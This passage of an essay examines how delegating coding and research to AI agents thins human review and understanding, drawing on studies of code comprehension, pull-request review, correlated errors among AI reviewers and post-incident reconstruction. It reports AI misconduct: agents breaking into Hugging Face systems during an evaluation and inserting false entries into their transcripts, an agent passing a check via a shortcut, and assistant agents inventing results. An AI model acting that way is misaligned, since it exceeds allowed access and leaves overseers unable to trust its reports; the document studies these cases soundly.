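*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an issue of the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter for engineering managers, describes a separate experiment with 69 participants, from bachelor's students to working professionals. They did two programming tasks, one with AI tools and one without. They then answered technical questions about their own code without using AI or going online.

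The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with AI and 100% without it. In the researchers' statistical model, using AI nearly halved the odds of a correct answer. The loss was statistically significant for open questions, such as why someone had implemented a feature in a particular way, but not for closed questions, such as where in the code something happens. Anyone can search the code to find where something happens, but the reason for a decision may not be written down anywhere, which is what Storey means by intent debt.

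AI helped participants most when they wrote a set of tests from scratch, but their understanding also fell most on that task. Median completion rose from 42.5% to 100% with AI, while correct answers to questions about the code fell from 100% to 67%. If the questions covered the code evenly, participants using AI could still explain more test code, because two thirds of a full set is more than the less than half that people finished without AI. However, a manager can easily see that a set of tests is unfinished, but cannot tell from a finished set which third its author is unable to explain.

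The direction was the same among professionals and researchers alone, although there were too few of them for a statistically significant result.

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chat assistant because it edits the files itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. According to Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot, and those with the agent scored substantially lower when asked to recall their code and explain its purpose. The agent helped with the initial task but left students unprepared to extend the website without it. Comprehension was also lower among students who pasted in prompts and accepted the agent's edits automatically. Accepting edits automatically is the most extreme form of light review. However, students who cared less about the task may have been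 more inclined to do this, so it may not have caused their low scores.

Other experiments have found no clear loss. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 computer science graduate students added features to an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores were no different. Since other people had written the codebase, the students had less understanding of their own to lose. They still delivered more code without understanding the system any better, so the amount of code that nobody understood may well have grown. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary of what appears to be a later version of this experiment, students who checked the assistant's output often understood considerably more.

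Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-participant experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference overall, although people who let the AI steer them struggled to explain code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Experiments of this size could easily miss a moderate loss. Together with the others, they suggest that people who use AI need not lose much understanding as long as they keep asking about and checking what it produces, but an automated pipeline makes such questions and checks unnecessary.

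### Two years of review in open-source AI projects

Experiments that last an hour or two cannot show how people behave over months of ordinary work. Bodkin and colleagues studied this longer-term behaviour using code review, which they treat as a rough indicator of human attention. They compared pull requests from the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. The pull requests came from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI.

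Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to about 17,700. It rose by 202% for contributors with some detected AI use and by 132% for the rest. Some of the rest were surely using AI too, since Bodkin and colleagues could detect only tools that leave a trace, such as a line in the commit message naming the tool. They found such traces in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026 and regard that as a minimum.

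| Merged pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person: no AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% |
| Reviewed by a person: AI use detected | none detected | 71% |
| Reviewed by a person: high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines: no AI use detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines: AI use detected | none detected | 1.4 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level where no AI use was detected and to 36% where it was. The proportion of pull requests that a person reviewed hardly changed, except among 42 high-volume accounts, where it fell. These accounts use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests and merged at least 300 in one of the quarters, though Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote the code. People review these accounts' pull requests least, yet the accounts' share of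 all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Part of the fall in their review rate comes from projects that joined the data later, since in repositories active throughout the period people reviewed a median of about 40% of these accounts' pull requests.

The evidence that pull requests with detected AI use are reviewed less often is also weaker than it looks. The gap was typically about eight percentage points, but it disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few busy projects may account for it. He et al. also found no such gap at the company they studied.

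### Why a steady review rate can hide thinner review

Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author filed a formal review. A review counts the same whether the reviewer read every line or glanced at the title and clicked "approve". The share of pull requests counted as reviewed therefore stays level even if reviews become more superficial or each one has to cover more code.

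Based on totals from Bodkin and colleagues, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Longer pull requests therefore account for roughly two thirds of the fall in comments per line, and fewer comments on each pull request account for the other third. Pull requests with detected AI use were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also drew about 1.1 comments. Reviewers seem to leave a similar number of comments however much code there is, and He and colleagues found a similar pattern.

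This could have happened without people understanding less. The line counts include machine-generated files and copied-in libraries, which nobody needs to discuss. Authors may have asked an AI model to tidy their code before submitting it, and automated reviewers may have dealt with the small faults that people used to point out. A growing number of new projects with looser habits could also have lowered the average, but that explains little, since the fall was nearly as large in the 332 repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues say that such measures do not prove that people understand less when they change, or that people understand enough when they stay stable.

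The innocent explanations are more reassuring about the quality of the code than about how well people understand it. Cleaner code gives a reviewer fewer faults to comment on, but she still needs longer to understand 600 lines than 370, unless much of the addition is filler. Nothing in the data suggests that reviewers are taking that extra time, though comment counts can't rule out that they are reading carefully and saying nothing.

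### Feeling that one understands

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI tools may produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. They base this argument on earlier research in psychology, philosophy and anthropology, and did not test scientists who use AI.

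One illusion Messeri and Crockett discuss is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. They had mistaken familiarity with the device, and perhaps the knowledge that somebody could explain it, for being able to explain it themselves. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to have a similar effect. The researcher who read that removing near-copies gained 1.2 points can repeat the finding fluently and may feel that she understands it until a colleague asks about legal text.

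They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit the AI tool. A team that receives several hundred results in a quarter could easily feel it has covered a question, although its agents may have run mainly the experiments that are simple to automate. Finally, they describe an illusion of objectivity, in which people forget that a tool's output reflects somebody's choices. Readers can easily make this mistake when an agent's summary gives a single score without mentioning the threshold behind it.

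The experiments on programmers support part of the argument. Before the search for errors, Oertel and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the two programs they had just produced. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for both, and 18 of 33 people rated the two programs equally. Some of them may have been right, because the programs were short. After the search, once the researchers had revealed the purpose of the study, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, including the 18 who had reported no difference between their two programs.

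But the ratings were somewhat informative, since someone who rated their understanding one point higher took about 20% less time to find each error. People also readily notice when they did not write something. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI. These students were judging authorship, though, and a person can know that she did not write a program and still wrongly believe that she understands it.

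Some people who understand less are aware of it. Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues reported that they understood their code less well when they used an agent, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A warning about overconfidence would do little for people who already know they are giving up understanding. It would be more useful to someone who has read only a well-written summary, because she hasn't seen the failed runs or confusing code that might make her doubt her understanding.

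### From short programs to months of research

All of these experiments concern code, but a research conclusion rests on more than code. A reader can reopen a program to see what it does, but she could not learn from the code of the near-copies filter that one of six tests accounted for nearly all of the gain, or that a run had crashed and restarted. She would need to look at the results and the logs, and to know what the agent had tried and abandoned and which checks it had never made. The experiment with 69 participants found the clearest loss on questions about reasons, which are very common in research, so people may well lose more understanding when they delegate research than when they delegate programming. But a person can sometimes judge a conclusion from two good graphs without following the code that produced them, and nobody seems to have compared the loss from delegating research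 with the loss from delegating programming.

The experiments also tested people within minutes or hours of finishing. People forget code they wrote by hand too, so over several months the advantage of having written it might shrink, especially the part that came from remembering particular lines. The loss could equally grow, because a developer who skipped the data-loading code in January has to catch up on it in February before they can understand a change to it. The participants never had to build on earlier work that they had not understood.

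It is unclear whether experienced researchers at AI companies would fare better than students and junior developers. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated themselves as better programmers found errors much faster, but those with more years of professional experience were, if anything, slightly slower. Neither result shows whether skilled people lose less understanding when they delegate. Only researchers who look at an agent's work can question it, though skilled ones may ask better questions.

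Bodkin and colleagues report that no frontier AI company has published any measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce. The remaining evidence is testimony, such as an Anthropic employee's description of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That could be one person's bad week, or it could be normal for a team that has merged eight times as much code as it used to. To find out, a company would have to ask its researchers to explain work they had accepted, including work they had never opened.

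## How unread errors survive and enter later research

The programmers Oertel and colleagues tested knew there were errors to find. A researcher gets no such warning about an agent's result, so she will look for an error only if something makes her suspect one.

### How people notice that a result is wrong

To notice an error, a person usually has to expect a certain result, see that the actual result differs, and know enough about the work to find the cause. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a researcher, given the name Ryo, doing this in a computational biology lab that tests how well AI agents analyse videos of fruit flies. In one task, the agent has to label each moment of a leg's movement as standing or swinging. Ryo first plots the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls.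 If the lines rose together, he would know that something had gone wrong before the labelling, because the labels depend on the leg's speed, which depends on its position.

The check takes seconds, but only because Ryo already knows how flies walk, which quantity to plot and in what order the analysis runs. General skill would not replace knowing the order of the analysis. Passi and Singh also describe an error that the plot would not reveal. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the graph looks plausible. Someone who knew that the data had moved between languages might check for the shift, but a more experienced biologist who didn't know this would have no reason to.

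The researcher who delegated the near-copies experiment can't complete any of the three steps. She thought removing near-copies might help a little, and a gain of 1.2 points fits that vague expectation. She can't tell from the average score that most of the gain comes from one test. If a colleague later fails to reproduce the gain, she won't think of the restart as a possible cause.

A reviewer with no expectation of her own may also adopt the agent's. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard analysis from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company that uses coding agents. They point out that a reviewer receives the agent's code along with the agent's explanation of it. After reading the explanation, she checks whether the code does what the agent intended, and may never ask whether the agent should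 have intended it. In the near-copies experiment, she would correctly confirm that the filter removes documents sharing 80% of their phrases, without thinking about legal contracts. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

Carlucci and colleagues also expect reviewers' sense of what is normal to drift. A reviewer judges a new change partly by comparing it with existing tests, documentation and earlier changes, and after some months the agent will have written much of that too. If the agent habitually makes a certain mistake, the mistake will start to look like the team's usual practice. These hypotheses are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns and did not observe any reviewers. They say that only the companies have the data to confirm the hypotheses.

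### Errors that tests do not catch

Tests catch mistakes that somebody anticipated and could state as a rule, such as a program that crashes or a change that breaks an existing feature. Even for ordinary software, passing them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents try to fix real bugs, and the fixes are graded with tests that people have screened for fairness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of 14,446 passing fixes failed a stronger set of tests. Some of the stronger tests may require more than the bug report did, so the true share of wrong fixes is probably lower.

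Research also has errors that have little to do with whether the code works. The table gives invented examples from the near-copies experiment. None of them would crash a program or make a normal software test fail.

| Error | How it could happen | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The agent also deletes passages repeated within a single document | Which kind of copying the researcher was asking about |
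| Wrong baseline | The agent compares the filtered model with an older one trained on less data | How the team trained the older model |
| Leaked data | The training data contains some of the test questions and their answers | Where the test questions came from |
| Metric satisfied without the intended result | The model gets better at one test's answer format, which raises the average | What each of the six tests measures |
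| Conclusion stronger than its evidence | The agent trains one pair of small models and reports that filtering improves accuracy | How much scores differ between two identical runs |

A team can turn some of this knowledge into tests. For example, someone who knows that test questions can leak into training data can write a program that searches for them, and it will then run on every experiment without anyone having to remember. But somebody has to understand the danger first. An agent can suggest tests too, but one that misread the request will probably test for the wrong thing.

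Ryo's lab found that an agent had passed an automatic check without doing the required analysis. The agent was supposed to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the check marked it as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The shortcut did no harm that time, but if the lab had saved the agent's code and reused it on other videos, the answer would have been wrong whenever the chosen fly was unusually fast or slow.

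### Two papers that their reviewers knew too well

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what informed readers see in an agent's research. The team took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

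The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with code to reproduce every result. People only fixed a bug in the agents' software, handled logistics, extended the deadline and asked for more readable writing. Yet the two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data and become less accurate when the data changes. The agent had to design a way to detect this drop in accuracy, preferably using the model's inner workings. It tried a few internal signals, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called that conclusion "a huge leap". He knew from experience that those signals fail, so he believed the experiments and rejected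 only the conclusion.

Nguyen also recognised the alternative alarm that the agent recommended. The paper described it inconsistently, so it was either an existing method or part of another existing method, depending on which description was correct. He asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public, since a poor imitation would make a weak baseline. Someone who had not read the earlier papers could easily have mistaken the alarm for a new method that outperformed competing ones.

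The other agent studied whether the personality traits of a language model correspond to directions in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that this measure could be circular, because a model might pick up the vocabulary without changing in any more interesting way. The agent also tried and failed to produce certain harmful behaviours in its models. Africa knew these behaviours are difficult to produce, so he mostly blamed the agent's small, homemade datasets. A reader without his experience might have concluded that the traits had no effect on harmful behaviour.

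AI reviewers had already raised many of these objections, so seeing them did not always take an informed person. The agents had regularly sent their drafts to other AI systems for review. One review noted that the traits were hand-picked, and another that six failed signals did not rule out a seventh. But the reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same basic approach. The human experts' advantage was largely knowing which objections mattered most. Someone reading such a paper quickly would have the same difficulty as the agents, because the fatal weakness appears in a long list of acknowledged limitations.

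Two papers can't show how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which may have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. They repeated the project on tables with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found much the same weaknesses, but both companies have since released stronger models. The questions were also unusually open-ended, whereas much of the work AI companies delegate has a clear target.

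Kirgis and colleagues also did not give the papers to equally skilled people who had never worked on those questions. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of what Nguyen and Africa noticed came from their months of work on the question and how much any good researcher would have seen. The two cases do show that working code is poor evidence of good research. A reviewer who only ran the code and confirmed that it reproduced the reported numbers would have found little reason to reject either paper.

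### How errors accumulate

Once a team accepts a wrong result, its members choose settings based on it, use it as a baseline and judge later results by their agreement with it. They may then mistake a correct result for an error because it contradicts the accepted one.

Suppose a conclusion rests on 20 earlier results, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so there is about a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. The table shows how this changes if a check finds some of the errors and the team corrects them.

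| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that each result is still wrong | At least one of 20 wrong | At least one of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 46% | 95% |
| One third | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| Two thirds | 1% | 18% | 63% |

These figures are illustrative, and one wrong result among 20 does not necessarily overturn the conclusion. The other 19 may be enough if each supports it separately. But if each experiment uses the settings that the previous one recommended, a single error can spoil every later result. This increases L, the time lost to an error, in the rule for skipping reviews.

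Now suppose that the errors share a cause because all 20 experiments use the same scoring program. The program has a 3% chance of being faulty, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance that at least one result is wrong is 3%, compared with 46% when errors are independent, but if one is wrong, they all are. The average number of wrong results is 0.6 in both cases. The team will run into trouble much less often, but it will get less warning. When errors are independent, a result that doesn't fit with the others gives somebody a reason to investigate, whereas 20 results with the same fault can agree perfectly.

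Repeated checking helps with a shared fault only if the checks are independent. If a reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing the faulty scoring program in each of the 20 experiments, the chance of missing it every time would be about 0.03%. But a reviewer who assumes that the program works will make the same assumption in all 20. If the reviewer is an AI model, it may make that assumption for every team in the company.

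### Automated review as a substitute for reading

A second AI system can read the work that people can't get to. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether, and AI reviewers do have advantages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One wrote that the AI had found a problem in raw code that a human reviewer would never have opened, and that the problem, if real, would invalidate the paper's core data. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, assistant agents invented or misreported results on five known occasions, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

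The best-known figure in favour of automated review is Anthropic's estimate that a Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had reached users despite whatever checks the company had, so the reviewer's catches would have added to what people already caught. But every bug in the analysis caused an incident that somebody noticed. A leaked test question or an exaggerated conclusion doesn't normally cause such an incident, so the analysis is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch errors in research. Anthropic also doesn't report how many bugs it examined or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. There is no particular reason to think the one-third row in the table above describes automated review of research.

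Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort. The models could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests.

| Model | Wrong fixes accepted at low effort | Wrong fixes accepted at high effort |
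|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (the largest) | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 (the smallest) | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers wrongly rejected a correct fix only 27 times in 315 reviews. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average. Such a check finds around half of the errors that the tests miss and seldom raises a false alarm, so it is well worth running on every change, but it is not a reason to stop reading the important changes.

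The true rate of missed errors may be lower than the table's figure. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the fix got wrong, and without those fixes the evidence that more effort helps is no longer convincing. In these disputed cases, the fix's author and the reviewer had both read the same bug report, but the report left unclear what the fix had to do. Shen and two colleagues wrote the paper, and two of the three work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers to approve code, so they had no obvious interest in making such reviewers look bad.

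### Do AI reviewers share the author's blind spots?

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI author for two reasons. The two models may have learned similar things from similar training data, making them prone to the same mistakes. They may also have worked from the same incomplete information, such as a vague request and the author's explanation of its work. *The End of Code Review* concedes that blind spots may overlap when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, and recommends requiring several different reviewers to agree.

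Using a different model for the second review seems to help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. If reviews caught the same shares of errors in the example of 20 results, the chance that at least one result is wrong would be about 29% with the first pair and 23% with the second. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Song also worked alone, used planted errors rather than naturally occurring ones, and had to discard one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

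More reviewers add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often the judges were wrong about the same pairs. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. For ten judges based on small, freely available models, ρ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, each choosing correctly more than 90% of the time on the main dataset, but ρ was 0.56, so all three together were worth only about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

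In one study, leading models from three competing companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google did, so having different developers apparently made little difference. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more overlap between models from the same developer, so using a reviewer from a different developer may still be worthwhile. But both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If the pattern continues, each new generation of reviewers will miss fewer errors, but a second reviewer will catch fewer of the errors the first one missed.

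Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on the main dataset, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time on that dataset, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group, because the small models were often wrong. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better. Mixing models therefore seems most useful where even the best reviewers struggle, which may well include judging research.

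It isn't clear why the errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers. If those people disagreed, some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

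Most of this research also compares judges with each other, while a research team needs to know whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected real cases of AI systems reviewing AI-written code but could not determine this, because public records rarely show which model a product uses or which defects the code contained. An AI company knows both for much of its own work, and could extend Pistillo and colleagues' proposed planted-flaw tests to the types of error in the earlier table.

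Using a different model as the reviewer would address only one of the two reasons for shared blind spots. If the researcher's two-sentence request doesn't make clear which kind of copying she meant, a reviewer model from another company also has to guess, and may make the same guess as the author. Giving the reviewer more background, such as the purpose of the experiment and what earlier experiments found, would help, but somebody on the team has to know these things to write them down.

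## Returning to unread work: why later investigation takes longer

Suppose the team accepted the 1.2-point gain in March and built the agent's filter into the program that prepares all its training data. In September, customers complain that the company's newest model mixes up the terms of similar contracts. By then, the researcher who requested the experiment has joined another team, and the company has retired the model that ran it. An engineer who never worked with her has to find out what went wrong.

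If the engineer had done the experiment by hand, she or the colleague who reviewed it might have suspected the filter as soon as they heard the complaint about the contracts. But the team read only a summary, so she has no reason to connect the complaint with an experiment about near-copies.

### From a complaint to a correction

His investigation has four steps, and some of them suffer more than others when nobody understood the work.

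| Step | If somebody understood the filter | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected work | A colleague remembers that such filters can remove contracts | He tests six months of changes to find the one responsible |
| Establish what happened | She explains the threshold and what it removes | He works it out from the code, the data and the logs |
| Find what depends on it | He searches the records for everything that used the filtered data | He does the same search |
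| Decide what to undo | The team redoes the results that missing legal text could have changed | The team redoes everything that used the filter, or guesses |

An investigator can do part of the search for a fault's cause without understanding the work. If the fault came from one of 300 changes, he can test the version halfway through for the fault and rule out half of the changes. Nine such tests are enough to find the change responsible. Programmers do this routinely, but here each test means training a model, and the fault may not show up in a model small enough to train cheaply.

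Finding what depends on a data filter takes about as long whether or not the team reviewed the filter when it was made, because the search relies on the team's records of which data went into which model. Deciding what to undo is harder, because an investigator can't judge whether a later result is still sound without knowing how it used the filtered data, and the team may not have read that result either.

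The burden of reconstruction is mainly the time he spends working out what happened. The rest of his time counts towards the loss from the error, L in the rule for skipping reviews, so leaving work unread can increase both.

### What makes reconstruction expensive

The engineer needs some information that neither the agent nor the researcher wrote down. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software engineering agents. One said he often has to ask a developer why code is written the way it is, because the reason was only passed on by word of mouth. The engineer can ask the researcher about the filter, but she never knew why the agent chose 80%.

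Her move to another team therefore matters less than if she had done the work herself, since she took less knowledge with her. But she knows which kind of copying she meant and how she planned to use the answer. Her two-sentence request included neither, so the agent's logs won't either. If she has left the company or forgotten, he can't recover either piece of information.

Losing the model that did the work is also less serious than it sounds. A language model doesn't normally remember earlier sessions. Even if the company still ran the old model, that model would have to read the logs, and its explanation of the choice would be partly a guess. The engineer does lose the chance to repeat the request several times on the same model and see whether it picks 80% again. He could try the current model, but it may behave differently. Participants in the interviews reported that a provider's update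 can change how an agent behaves when the team has changed nothing, and that even the same version can score differently on two runs.

Meanwhile, other work has accumulated on top of the filter. In software, this makes the original harder to read. One participant found the same thousand lines of code in two places because an agent had not removed the old version, so readers had to understand both. In research, it mostly increases the number of results to check. If each result feeds into two new ones the following month, one result from March has 14 descendants by June and 126 by September.

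Finally, there may be too much to read. One participant used to see a few hundred lines of code in a week's changes and now sees 10,000 or 20,000, and he says people have started to give up. The logs of how agents produced that code are probably even longer, because they include the failed attempts.

### Giving the problem back to the agents

The teams Lyu and colleagues studied often knew that they were creating problems for later. When code worked, they had a reason to put off understanding it. One participant said that "if it works, you keep moving forward", but when you later want to restructure the code, "you have no way to begin". Another knew there was a "landmine" in his AI-generated code but felt he had no choice but to carry on. Lyu and colleagues call this deliberate postponement "comprehension debt". The term is narrower than "cognitive debt" because it excludes gaps that a team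 hasn't noticed.

When such code broke, some teams gave the bug back to an AI system. "People cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it," one participant said. The AI diagnosed and fixed the fault, and the team ran regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Lyu and colleagues conclude that this "bypassed rather than repaid" the debt. The practice kept maintenance going but left the team more dependent on AI. The researchers also surveyed 80 other people who build such agents, and 53.9% rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the survey.

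Leaving repairs to the AI is reasonable as long as it can find the fault and the tests cover what matters. But each repair is another change that nobody understands, so if the AI gets stuck, people will have more unfamiliar code to deal with than when they stopped reading it. The AI may also fix the symptom and leave the cause in place. If the engineer asks an agent only to make the model better at contracts, it might add more legal text to the training data. The scores would recover while the filter kept removing contracts.

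Another option is to discard the old code and have an AI rewrite it from the specification and tests. Lyu and colleagues call this "regenerative software", and 67.1% of those surveyed rated it effective. A research team can do something similar by repeating an experiment with a more careful request. This limits how long reconstruction takes for small experiments, because nobody needs to spend three days deciphering an experiment that takes one day to repeat. But the better answer only helps with decisions the team makes from now on. The engineer still has to find out which earlier decisions relied on the old answer, and he can't cheaply retrain the company's newest model.

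The study is good evidence that teams knowingly defer understanding, but not of the consequences. All 20 participants build the kind of agents they described, 15 work at large technology companies, and nobody timed an investigation.

Other people discover the gap in their understanding only when something fails. The Anthropic employee who admitted to losing track of their own work feels on good days that everything is automated and better than they could ever manage. They realise how little they understand on days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". If this is common, people find out they don't understand their work just when they most need to understand it.

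### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented attempt to reconstruct a large amount of agent activity came after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The case concerns the agents' conduct, not their research conclusions, so it can't show how often unread research is wrong. But like the engineer, the investigators had to work out afterwards what agents had done while nobody was following closely.

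| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 29 July | Outside investigators begin work at OpenAI |
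| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Once OpenAI was investigating, it needed only about a day to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server, and the company had then replaced two of those credentials. The companies could match these details without knowing what the agents had been trying to do.

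Explaining the agents' behaviour was much harder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

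The investigators therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to check. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but a message or a line of reasoning usually made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the agents' claims.

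Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, much as Carlucci and colleagues expect human reviewers to do with an agent's explanation of its code. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

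The investigators also struggled to find all the relevant material. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who did most of the transcript analysis, says their understanding "shifted greatly" on this last visit and they had been missing key parts of the story until almost the end. He half-jokingly calls the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI.

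Parts of the incident remained uncertain when the reports came out. Most transcripts lacked small pieces of the agents' activity, and about 7% contained false entries inserted by the agents, although those METR found were all small and easy to spot. An analysis agent sorted 100 of the attacking agents by their apparent motives, but nobody had time to check the results carefully. OpenAI had also shut down and locked away the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't run it again to test their explanations. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

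OpenAI had to decide what to undo long before anyone had a full explanation. It blocked the evaluation and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had since found.

### Why the dates don't measure reconstruction cost

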